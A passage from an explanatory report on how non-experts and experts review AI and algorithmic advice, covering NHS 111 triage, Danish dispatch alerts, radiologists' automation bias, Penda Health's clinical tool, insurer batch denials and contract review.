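Both departures gave the caller more care than the program would have. When a caller at a third site refused an ambulance and needed a lower level of care, the handler brought in a clinical supervisor before booking an appointment. These are only a few observations, but they are consistent with staff who could justify extra caution on their own and wanted someone to back them when they offered less care.

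Managers at the 999 centre added the supervisors, who were nurses and paramedics, to the original plan because the developers could not make the software deal with complex cases. One handler said that without a supervisor she would always err on the side of caution. The centre also taught handlers some medicine, such as what happens during a stroke, although the program was meant to make this unnecessary. *Risk work in NHS 111* (2017), based on 356 hours of observation at five NHS 111 sites, likewise found that handlers used interpretation and judgement, and passed some of the risk to clinicians and callers.

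The downside of caution is easier to gauge in a large set of calls about children. Lewis, Simpson and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients*, analysed 972,221 such calls from Yorkshire and the Humber between 2014 and 2017.

| Final advice | Handler alone | Clinician involved |
|---|---|---|
| Care at home | 0.9% | 31% |
| See a GP or other primary care | 73% | 45% |
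| Go to an emergency department | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| Ambulance | 5.3% | 2.4% |

Children the clinicians sent to an emergency department were more likely to need admission than those sent by handlers, which suggests that the clinicians chose better. Children the clinicians advised to stay at home were also less likely to enter hospital by another route within a week. Lewis and colleagues also cite research in which clinicians downgraded 74% of the calls they reassessed.

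The gap should not be attributed entirely to medical knowledge, because handlers did not pass calls on at random and clinicians had permission to depart from the program's standard advice. Some handlers may have known that a child could stay at home but lacked the authority to say so.

### Two calls that did not fit

Coroners in England and Wales write to public bodies when an inquest reveals a risk of further deaths. HSJ's *Young children among 11 deaths sparking concerns over 111/999 software* counted 11 such reports about NHS Pathways since 2015. These reports can't show how often the program or its users fail, because millions of uneventful calls never reach a coroner, but they describe in unusual detail what a handler knew and what she lacked.

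NHS England's July letter concerns Oliver Shelley, who died in July 2024 after his family told the service that they feared meningitis. The handler looked for a meningitis pathway and asked a senior colleague, who was also not a clinician. Unable to settle on a main symptom, the handler then put the case in the queue for a clinician. The program has no meningitis pathway because it sorts callers by symptom and does not make diagnoses. According to NHS England, choosing rash, vomiting, headache or behaviour change would have led to a question about a rash that doesn't fade under pressure, and then to an emergency ambulance.

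Understanding how the system worked would probably have changed the outcome of this call. The handler needed to know only that it was organised by symptom and that several routes led to the same question, not how it made its calculations. The German bank adviser could misdescribe her system and still spot its mistake because she didn't have to choose what it would ask. A handler does have to choose, so misunderstanding the program can change which questions the caller is asked. The escalation was correct under the rules, but it moved the patient into a queue. The ambulance trust has since told staff to involve a clinician earlier when symptoms are multiple or unclear.

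In the second case, a hospital sent Muluembet Yohanes home three days after brain surgery, with written advice to get medical help immediately if she vomited more than once. Four days later her son told NHS 111 about the operation and said she had been vomiting for 48 hours. The program had no neurosurgery pathway. The handler wrongly recorded a "head injury", which raised the call's priority, according to the coroner, Lee (2026), in *Report to Prevent Future Deaths*. A clinician rang back within an hour and advised her to stay at home and drink. She had a seizure and a cardiac arrest the next day and later died. Lee could not say whether earlier treatment would have saved her.

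Neither the handler nor the clinician asked whether the hospital had told the patient what to watch for. Asking this requires no medical training, and the clinician's expertise did not make up for the missing answer, which was on a sheet of paper the patient already had.

In its August reply, NHS England (2026) declined to add a prompt about neurosurgery, because no program can list every procedure. It pointed to an existing route for patients with instructions from a hospital, and promised to review how it trains handlers to use it. This is a reasonable position on the software, but handlers must still recognise when the route applies. The program also includes a question about operations in the past seven days, but some calls never reach it because earlier answers have already produced an outcome.

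A handler has even less chance of noticing that the program's rules are too lax or too strict, because someone who knows only one program has nothing to compare it with. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Theo Tuikubulau Prevention of Future Deaths Report* (2026) concerns a three-year-old who died of sepsis in 2022. The inquest heard that NHS Pathways and another triage system were likely to lead to different ambulance responses for the same breathing problems.

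### Dispatchers who did not act on alerts

A Danish trial tested software that prompts emergency dispatchers to treat a call as more urgent. Copenhagen's dispatchers are nurses and paramedics with far more training than NHS 111 handlers, but they can't see the patient either. The software analysed each call live and displayed an alert if it detected a probable cardiac arrest. Dispatchers could ignore the alert or send an ambulance and a doctor.

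Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, found that machine-learning software alone detected 85.0% of 1,110 arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. For the trial, a computer randomly showed or hid the software's alert on each flagged call. Among the 654 calls that proved to be arrests and met the trial's other conditions, dispatchers recognised 93.1% when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they did not, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

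Alerts could still help, since the trial's results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points in recognition to a gain of about 7. Dispatchers already recognised nine in ten of these arrests without alerts, so alerts could have added at most 9.5 points, less than the 10-point difference the researchers had planned the trial around.

Still, dispatchers missed the arrest in 22 calls where they saw an alert. About 82% of alerts were false, so they had some reason to be sceptical. The tool also gave no reasons, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so a dispatcher could not check whether an alert came from a description of gasping or a wrongly transcribed word. The trial did not test whether reasons would have helped.

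If dispatchers had followed every alert, including the hidden ones, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. An alert that is usually wrong can still be worth following, because missing an arrest is much worse than sending an ambulance unnecessarily. A dispatcher can't work this out from the call alone. Someone has to tell her how often the tool has been wrong, and the ambulance service has to decide in advance whether it can spare the vehicles.

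Evidence since then is less direct. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a review from November 2025, reports "clear potential" in such software and cites an analysis of 108,607 past Copenhagen calls. Recordings can show what a program would have detected, but not whether people would have acted on it, which was the difficulty in the trial. Other on-screen information has had a similarly small effect. In *Impact of caller's degree-of-worry on triage response in out-of-hours telephone consultations*, a randomised trial from 2019, showing call handlers how worried the caller was did not change their triage.

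### Raising a level and lowering it

A nurse or call handler needs only one good reason to raise the suggested urgency, and does not have to know what is wrong. The nurse may see the patient wince, or the handler may hear that a hospital told the patient to watch for vomiting. Lowering the urgency is harder, because the nurse or handler has to be confident that the patient has none of the serious conditions behind the suggestion. Chest pain may come from a pulled muscle, but they have to rule out a heart attack before lowering the urgency.

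Changing what happens after an urgent alert can require still more knowledge. Scientific American describes Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, who was caring for a woman with very low blood pressure when a sepsis alert appeared. The protocol called for intravenous fluids. Hart didn't dispute that the woman was very ill, but he saw a dialysis catheter, realised that her kidneys could not clear the fluid, and refused a direct instruction to give it. A doctor overheard and ordered a drug instead. Hart needed to understand what the catheter meant and be willing to argue with his superior, but he didn't need to know how the alert worked. This is Hart's own account, and the hospital would not comment on the case.

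A hospital might therefore let non-experts raise a suggested level but never lower it. This greatly reduces the medical knowledge they need for any single patient. It doesn't help them notice a reason to raise the level, though, and it leaves most mistakes in place if a system tends to rate patients as too urgent. Wong and Wong tested their AI on 236 past cases and grouped the levels into three bands. The AI put 30 patients in too urgent a band and 3 in one that was not urgent enough. Under the upward-only rule, even a perfect approver could have corrected only those 3. They were the more dangerous mistakes, but somebody with clinical training would have to deal with the other 30.

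The effect also depends on whether the software or the nurse sets the initial urgency level. If the software sets it and the nurse may only raise it, the American hospitals might keep much of their larger fast-track group. If the software may only raise the nurse's level, it could not add patients to that group and would work more like the Danish alerts.

Medical Xpress (2013) reported researchers' view that a triage system for people without clinical expertise will inevitably err towards caution. That is tolerable if a clinician soon reviews the cautious cases and redirects some of them. When clinicians are scarce, every unnecessary increase in urgency puts another person ahead of someone who is really ill. The handler who raised the urgency doesn't know about that person because she deals only with her own caller.

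## Doctors who sign outside their speciality or in bulk

A medical licence lets a doctor approve many more kinds of diagnosis and treatment than she can judge well. An emergency physician may have to act on an AI's reading of a chest X-ray at night, when no radiologist is on duty. An insurer's medical director may sign refusals of treatment in fields he has never practised. Other doctors have the right expertise but approve so many cases at once that they can't use it.

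### Chest X-rays with right and wrong advice

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) was an early test of how much the speciality matters. It involved 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short description and a suggested diagnosis. Six of the suggestions were right and two, for randomly chosen patients, were wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI.

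In the two cases where the advice was wrong, 28% of the radiologists got both right and 28% got both wrong. Among the other doctors, 17% got both right and 42% got both wrong. The rest in each group got one right, so accuracy with wrong advice must have been about 50% for radiologists and 38% for the other doctors. With right advice, accuracy was roughly 40 points higher in each group.

The radiologists' training therefore made them more accurate than the other doctors by about the same margin whether the advice was right or wrong. Their accuracy fell about as much as the other doctors' did when the advice was wrong rather than right. The experiment had no group without advice, so it doesn't show how many of these mistakes the doctors would have made anyway.

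Radiologists also rated advice lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as often, so a doctor who says she distrusts AI may still sign what it suggests.

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) tested whether marking the suspicious area on the X-ray helps. The analysis covered 222 doctors. The marks improved the performance of those in internal and emergency medicine by 5.7%, which brought them level with the radiologists. The radiologists improved by 3.4%, but that gain could have been due to chance. The two gains are too close to establish that non-specialists benefit more. All the advice was right this time, so the experiment can't show whether a mark in the wrong place would mislead them.

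### Experience within a speciality

Specialists also differ from one another. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

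| Task and doctors | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays: radiologists | about 90% | about 50% |
| Chest X-rays: internal and emergency medicine | about 75% | about 38% |
| Mammograms: very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Mammograms: moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammograms: inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |

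The most and least experienced mammogram readers differed in accuracy by less than three points when the AI's advice was correct, but by nearly 26 points when it was wrong. A hospital whose AI is usually right could therefore employ both kinds of reader for months and see little difference between them. Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases in which the AI was wrong, although few hospitals would buy a tool that erred as often as this one.

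*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation of breast imaging, also found that more training strongly protected against automation bias. It involved only 20 trainee doctors, who judged written descriptions instead of images.

Computer aid can also make the best readers miss more cancers. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* summarises a re-analysis of 50 professionals who read 180 mammograms with and without an older detection program. With the program's help, the 44 weaker readers detected 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, while the six best readers detected 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones. The program had found most of the easier cancers, so perhaps readers stopped looking too soon when it didn't mark a difficult one. Six readers are too few to be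 sure, but a hospital shouldn't assume that a tool that helps its general doctors won't make its specialists less accurate.

### Errors planted in a language model's advice

Newer trials use language models, which give advice in fluent prose. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

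Half the doctors received recommendations without errors and scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points across all six cases. If the errors only affected scores on the three altered cases, the doctors lost an average of about 28 points on those. The trial didn't compare specialists with other doctors, but it shows that wrong recommendations can still considerably worsen doctors' reasoning after they have taken a course on AI's weaknesses.

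More specific information about the tool's reliability may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 doctors a similar task with a newer version of ChatGPT. Some also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a rating and a coloured light based on the judgement of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The trial tested both kinds of information together, so it can't show how much each one helped.

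*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 American radiologists on 20 difficult cases with scans, leaving the model's own mistakes in place. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI. Others saw five possible diagnoses ranked by likelihood, a format that resembles how doctors are taught to think. When the top diagnosis was wrong, these radiologists gave it as their own answer in 63% to 80% of cases. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time.

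However, the formats weren't equally accurate. The model's first choice was right in 65% of cases when it produced a list and 80% when it wrote out its reasoning. When the researchers kept only cases in which the three formats they tested were all right or all wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage, so some of its benefit may have come from better answers.

In the widest comparison of expertise, nearly 800 people, from members of the public to medical students and primary care doctors, diagnosed skin conditions. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that a language model's explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If both figures are percentage-point changes from the same baseline, the explanations help lay people on average only when the AI is right more than about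 62% of the time (21 ÷ 34).

Primary care doctors aren't skin specialists, but their accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, and they deferred to wrong advice less than medical students did. General clinical experience therefore seems to give doctors some protection outside their own field, although even these doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

### Specialists who misjudge what the AI adds

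Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, while information about the patient's circumstances did. Specialists who combine their own knowledge well with the AI's should do better with it than without it, so the result suggests that these radiologists did not combine the two well.

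Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated those predictions as independent of their own reading, although both were based partly on the same image.

An AI's agreement with a radiologist is stronger evidence when the two readings are independent. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the scan. The radiologist's reading alone would raise the probability to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and so would the AI's prediction alone. If the two were independent, the odds would multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if both reacted to the same faint shadow, the probability would stay close to 80%. A radiologist who overlooks this will be too confident when the AI agrees with her.

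Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist than to a radiologist with AI help. This is a problem for laws and hospital policies that require a doctor to approve every AI output. A radiologist's sign-off could still be useful, because she may know something about the patient that the AI doesn't, but her speciality alone doesn't guarantee that it will be.

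Doctors may also fail to learn from results they can see. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which physicians worked with an AI that wrongly sorted patients into two groups. The treatment worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and for neither group in the second. The physicians had the information to see that the sorting was wrong but trusted it anyway, and in the second experiment they did not notice that the treatment was useless.

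### Clinical officers in Kenya

AI advice might be most useful to clinicians with broad responsibilities and little specialist training. At Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi, clinical officers with three years of training and a supervised year of practice treat everything from infections in babies to high blood pressure, often with no senior colleague to consult.

Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check the clinical officer's findings, diagnosis and prescriptions in the background as she records them, rather than proposing a decision first. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow one comes with advice she can ignore. A red alert interrupts her until she acknowledges it, but she can still leave her decision unchanged.

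Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public (2026) that she heard a whooshing sound when she listened to an infant with her stethoscope. She credited the tool and said that on another day she would have sent the child home. A specialist confirmed a heart problem. Njeri needed only enough training to recognise the sound and refer the child.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers with and without the AI tool. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records without knowing which group each came from, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. However, two reviewers of the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

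At first, clinical officers with the tool left almost as many red alerts unresolved as the comparison group, for whom the software recorded alerts but did not show them. Branch managers and high-performing colleagues then coached the officers who had the tool, and Penda told each of these officers how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers. Their share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, while the comparison group's stayed at about 40%. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% lower after the coaching began.

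The colours were only a rough guide to quality. Reviewers found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the final mark for treatment was green, so a clinical officer could not take green as proof that her plan was sound. When the final mark for diagnosis was red, reviewers found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits. In the rest, they did not consider the diagnosis she had kept a serious mistake.

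*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports the latest outcome data, from a randomised trial with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the estimate slightly favoured the AI group, but the difference was not significant. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI to one more.

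Experts rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's records more highly. Better records don't necessarily mean healthier patients, particularly in primary care, where most people recover within two weeks. There were too few hospital admissions and deaths to compare the groups reliably, with 14 in the AI group and 17 in the other.

An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinical officers followed the advice completely in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the officers' responses justified only 28% of the time, which suggests that they often relied too little on the advice.

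They also sometimes accepted bad advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when Penda used an earlier version of the tool. Physicians found harmful recommendations in 115 of them, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final record. In 118 other cases, the clinical officer's original notes contained a risk that was entirely absent from the final record.

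Penda's own audit of the earlier version found no unsafe advice in the 99 cases it could assess. If 7.8% of cases contained harmful advice, as in the later review, the chance of finding none in 99 would be about one in 3,000. The two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards, or the tool had changed.

None of these studies tested the same tool with specialists, so they don't establish that clinical officers gain more than specialists would. Penda also audits its clinics regularly, and Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might help more where care is already worse.

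### Denials signed in batches at Cigna

In most of these experiments, a doctor judges a few dozen cases at most. Her hundredth approval of the day may be quite different from her sixth. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance examined how people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

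The best-known example of bulk approval comes from American health insurance. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PXDX flagged claims where the diagnosis and the test or treatment were not on Cigna's list of accepted pairs. Doctors then signed the denials in batches, and a former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

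At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, 300,000 denials would take doctors only 100 hours in total. At two minutes per claim, they would take 10,000 hours. A doctor who signs a batch may not look at any of the claims in it, so the average doesn't show that someone looked at each claim for about a second. A leading specialist signing this way would catch no more errors than a newly qualified doctor, so requiring signers to be competent in the relevant field would not help unless the rule also gave them time to review the claims.

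Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PXDX was simple sorting technology that did not use AI, and that it helped pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive procedures. Cigna also said these reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care.

The first point fairly corrects accounts that call the case an AI scandal, but it doesn't address the complaint that doctors signed medical judgements without making them. A patient who has already had the test can still be left with the bill. The speed of the review, though, doesn't show how many denials were wrong. If the list of accepted pairs was sound, most of the denials could have been right even though nobody read the files.

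Customers sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v Cigna*). In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest go ahead. The ruling decided only whether the customers' allegations were enough to support a lawsuit, not whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

### The 90% reversal rate in the UnitedHealth lawsuit

The 90% error rate sometimes attributed to Cigna's system comes from a lawsuit against another insurer, UnitedHealth, filed in Minnesota in November 2023. The case, *Estate of Lokken v UnitedHealth Group*, concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long an older patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the tool's predictions to cut off payment too early, and that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed.

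UnitedHealth says the tool does not make coverage decisions and only helps to plan a patient's care. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs continue with claims that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and that it failed to act in good faith. As in the Cigna case, the ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

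The 90% figure, even if accurate, covers only denials that were appealed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with 99,800 denials left uncontested. The reversals alone can't show how many of those were wrong. If every reversal corrected a mistake, the error rate for all denials would be 0.18% if the uncontested denials were all right, and at least 99.98% if they were all wrong.

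The patients who appeal are also self-selected. They may have stronger cases, more money at stake or a relative who can handle the paperwork, so the reversal rate probably overstates the error rate among those who don't appeal. But some patients with equally strong cases will be too ill to appeal, or won't know that they can.

A reversal doesn't always mean the first doctor misjudged the evidence she had, since an appeal can bring in records she never saw. The insurer may also agree to pay because a dispute would cost more than the treatment. To estimate how often the original denials were wrong, independent clinicians would have to review a random sample of all denials, including those patients never contested.

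## Contract review: what lawyers and business managers catch

Doctors who sign outside their speciality still have general medical training, but purchasing managers usually have no legal training. They often know the deal better than the company's lawyers do, so they can catch some mistakes in an AI's review that a lawyer would miss. They will also miss some that a junior lawyer would catch.

### From a list of acceptable terms to a signature

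Many companies keep a list, often called a playbook, of the contract terms they will accept. The legal department writes it so that other staff can handle routine contracts. For each subject, the list may give a preferred term, a fallback that a manager can accept, and a limit beyond which the manager must ask a lawyer. A company might prefer to pay suppliers after 60 days, accept as few as 30, and send anything shorter to its lawyers.

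*ContractEval* (2025), a test of language models on commercial contracts, explains that junior legal assistants commonly picked out the clauses on particular risks, such as who owns a patent or when the contract ends. Saltykov writes in *Artificial Intelligence in Contract Work* that companies' legal and purchasing teams now use language models to draft, review and summarise contracts.

A typical tool summarises the contract, compares each clause with the company's list of preferred terms, flags the departures and proposes new wording. For example, if the supplier wants payment within 14 days and the company prefers 30, the tool flags the clause and suggests 30. The manager reads the summary and the flags, then signs, sends the edits to the supplier, or refers the contract to a lawyer. A signed contract binds the company even where the summary was wrong.

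If the tool doesn't flag a clause, the clause may be harmless, or the tool may have overlooked it, misread it or had nothing on the list to compare it with. *ContractEval* tested 19 models on 41 kinds of legal risk and found them significantly less accurate on uncommon or long clauses. Newer models are probably better, but a missing flag is still likely to be least reliable for an unusual clause, and the manager is unlikely to have seen a similar one before.

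The contract itself may contain mistakes. Spellbook, which sells AI tools for contract work, found drafting errors in 60% of more than 3,000 contracts, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Analysis of over 3,000 contracts finds 60 percent had drafting errors*. The high-risk errors were mostly in provisions on payment, liability and disputes. Spellbook benefits from drawing attention to human error, but AI review could also miss some of these errors. A tool that checks one clause at a time could describe two contradictory clauses accurately without reporting the contradiction.

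### What a manager can judge

A purchasing manager can check the price, dates and deliverables in a contract against what he agreed with the supplier. Lawyers sometimes get such details wrong. LawNext, a legal news site, describes a study in which AI tools and experienced in-house lawyers drafted contract terms. When one task called for a 10% penalty, a lawyer wrote 9%, while all the AI tools got the figure right. But the AI tools did badly on a task that combined a template, a term sheet and emails, and only the lawyer copied the company details completely from a screenshot. A manager who deals with the company every week could have noticed the wrong penalty or the incomplete company details.

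A business manager may also know facts that aren't in any of the documents. In *AI Didn't Replace Lawyers. It Gave Us the 48-Page Contract*, the law firm Harris Sliwoski describes an AI-drafted agreement with a Chinese manufacturer whose official Chinese name nobody had confirmed. The firm adds that a clause giving the buyer ownership of a mould is more useful when the buyer knows the mould's location. A ban on substitute components achieves little until somebody lists the approved ones.

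The same agreement had problems that a manager would probably miss. It made the English text authoritative, although the buyer would probably have to enforce the agreement in China, and it relied on American-style court orders. The manager could understand every word of both provisions without realising that they might be of little use against the factory.

Legal knowledge matters most when clauses change one another. In a dispute over a 48-page contract, a lawyer at Harris Sliwoski had to trace six provisions to answer one basic question. One provision incorporated another, which contained an exception. A third seemed to cancel that exception, depending on a definition in an unrelated section. After several attempts, the lawyer still could not tell what the contract required, so a manager should not expect to settle such a question by reading more carefully.

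If the manager refers a contract, he also has to tell the lawyer what matters. *LexPilot* (2026) describes a small study in which 16 undergraduates read about a real civil case for two minutes and then wrote a request for legal advice from memory. The eight law students included 86.6% of the key details, while the eight students without legal training included 68.1% in requests that were nearly as long. A manager can forward the contract instead of describing it from memory, but it won't contain what the supplier promised on the phone, so the lawyer may need to ask him about the deal.

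### An invented example: a liability cap that leaves out data loss

In this invented example, a small company stores patient records for clinics. A chain of clinics sends it a contract worth €10,000 a month, and one of the company's sales managers reviews it with an AI tool. His company's list lets him accept any contract that limits the company's liability to 12 months' fees. The tool's summary reads "Provider's liability limited to 12 months' fees", and the tool flags nothing.

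The summary comes from clause 14.2, on page 19:

> The Provider's total liability for Covered Claims shall not exceed the fees paid in the previous 12 months.

Clause 1.9, on page 3, defines the term:

> "Covered Claims" means all claims under this Agreement except claims arising from the loss or corruption of Customer Data.

The summary gives the right figure but omits the exception for data loss, probably the worst accident that could happen to a company that stores records. Suppose a failed backup destroys the records, and the clinics spend €900,000 rebuilding them. The manager believes his company would owe at most €120,000, but the clinics could claim the full €900,000 unless another clause or a rule of law limits the claim.

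| Check | Result | Does it find the exception? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the summary's figure with clause 14.2 | Both give 12 months' fees | No |
| Compare the cap with the company's list | The cap is acceptable | No |
| Search the contract for "liability" | Finds clause 14.2 but not the definition | No |
| Search for "data" | Finds the definition among many other results | Yes, if he reads them all |
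| Look up the capitalised terms in clause 14.2 | Leads to clause 1.9 | Yes |
| Ask the tool what the company would owe if it lost all the records, and read the clauses it cites | May lead to clause 1.9 | Perhaps |
| Send every contract that involves customer data to a lawyer | The lawyer reads the cap with its definitions | Very probably |

The best check for a non-lawyer is to look up the capitalised terms. Contracts usually capitalise the terms they define, which a manager can learn in a minute. But the manager has to read clause 14.2 itself to find the term "Covered Claims", because the summary left it out.

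Asking about a specific accident also uses the manager's knowledge of which accidents would hurt his company most. This is better than asking "Is the liability clause acceptable?", to which the tool could answer yes by applying the company's list. However, the tool may repeat its omission and cite only clause 14.2, in which case the manager learns nothing about clause 1.9.

Once he finds the exception, he still needs a lawyer to work out its effect and propose new wording. A small change could reverse who benefits, and the same summary could describe both versions. The exception currently helps the clinics, because they can claim more than the cap for lost data. But if clause 14.2 made the provider liable "only for Covered Claims, up to the fees paid in the previous 12 months", the clinics could recover nothing for lost data.

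A tool could make this mistake and still do well on a test of finding individual clauses, because it found the right clause but missed the connection. *A Short Survey of Viewing Large Language Models in Legal Aspect* (2023) notes that a contract summary may need to emphasise obligations and exceptions. A company could require its tool to list the exceptions to every liability clause. This would make the omission less likely, but the manager would still have to check the list against the contract.

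### Little direct evidence about managers

There appears to be no published study of non-lawyers approving contracts that an AI has reviewed. Nobody seems to have measured how often they notice a clause the AI missed, how often they wrongly reject a sound contract, or whether their approval improves the result.

The closest design is *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, a trial planned for January 2026. Managers in HR and finance all review the same drafts, which contain deliberately planted errors, but the researchers vary how they present the AI assistant. The researchers planned to measure how many errors the managers find, when the managers escalate, and how confident the managers are in signing off. The trial could show whether the way a company describes its AI tool affects how carefully managers review the tool's work. It would reveal less about clauses that managers read carefully but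 misunderstand.

Most of the other relevant experiments used law students, who know more law than a purchasing manager. These experiments also usually measured the work that students produced with AI, whereas the manager approves finished work.

### Reviewers who checked court files with AI

One experiment asked people to accept or reject an AI's recommendations on legal documents. It concerned default judgments, which an American court can grant to a creditor when the person being sued doesn't respond, though the court must still check the creditor's papers. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted such judgments and found that 4% had major defects that should have prevented judgment.

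The researchers built a tool that examines a case file (about 55 pages on average) and recommends whether it satisfies each of seven requirements. It explains each recommendation and links to the relevant passages. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Some had the tool and others worked without it.

| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
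|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit for suing | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Judgment request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Average | 88.4% | 92.7% | 93.7% |

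The tool made students about five points more accurate on average and 26% faster. Students with the tool were slightly more accurate than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, but these differences could have been due to chance.

Worledge and colleagues also found some overreliance. Students with the tool corrected most of its mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that students without it had judged correctly. The averages imply that students also overrode some correct recommendations. The AI was wrong in 7.3% of decisions. If students corrected just over half of those errors but finished only one percentage point ahead of the AI, they must have overturned about 3% of its correct recommendations.

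The experiment's findings apply fairly well to a manager who compares dates, amounts and names in a contract with the passages an AI cites. They apply less well to clauses that affect one another. Establishing the chain of ownership took more reasoning than most of the other checks, and students found only half of the defects in it, with or without the tool. Six defects are weak evidence, but they give no reason to expect that AI help would stop reviewers from missing such defects.

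Citations are also better at exposing a false statement than an omission. In the liability example, a link to clause 14.2 would have confirmed the summary's figure and made the manager more confident. The students also had a fixed list of requirements, so they knew what to look for, whereas a manager often has to notice a problem that isn't on his company's list.

An earlier experiment with 206 law students gives a reason to show reviewers the original text. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) tested AI help with legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. Worledge and colleagues report that highlighting relevant passages cut the time students needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone improved neither their speed nor the quality of their work. A manager might also benefit more from highlighted clauses than from a summary, but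 would find the clauses harder to interpret than a law student would.

### Law students who learned from AI and then worked without it

A manager who reads an AI summary first might understand the contract better, or he might stop thinking about it. A trial at the University of Minnesota tested a similar question with about 100 law students. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues, 2026) gave them four tasks, which Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes in detail:

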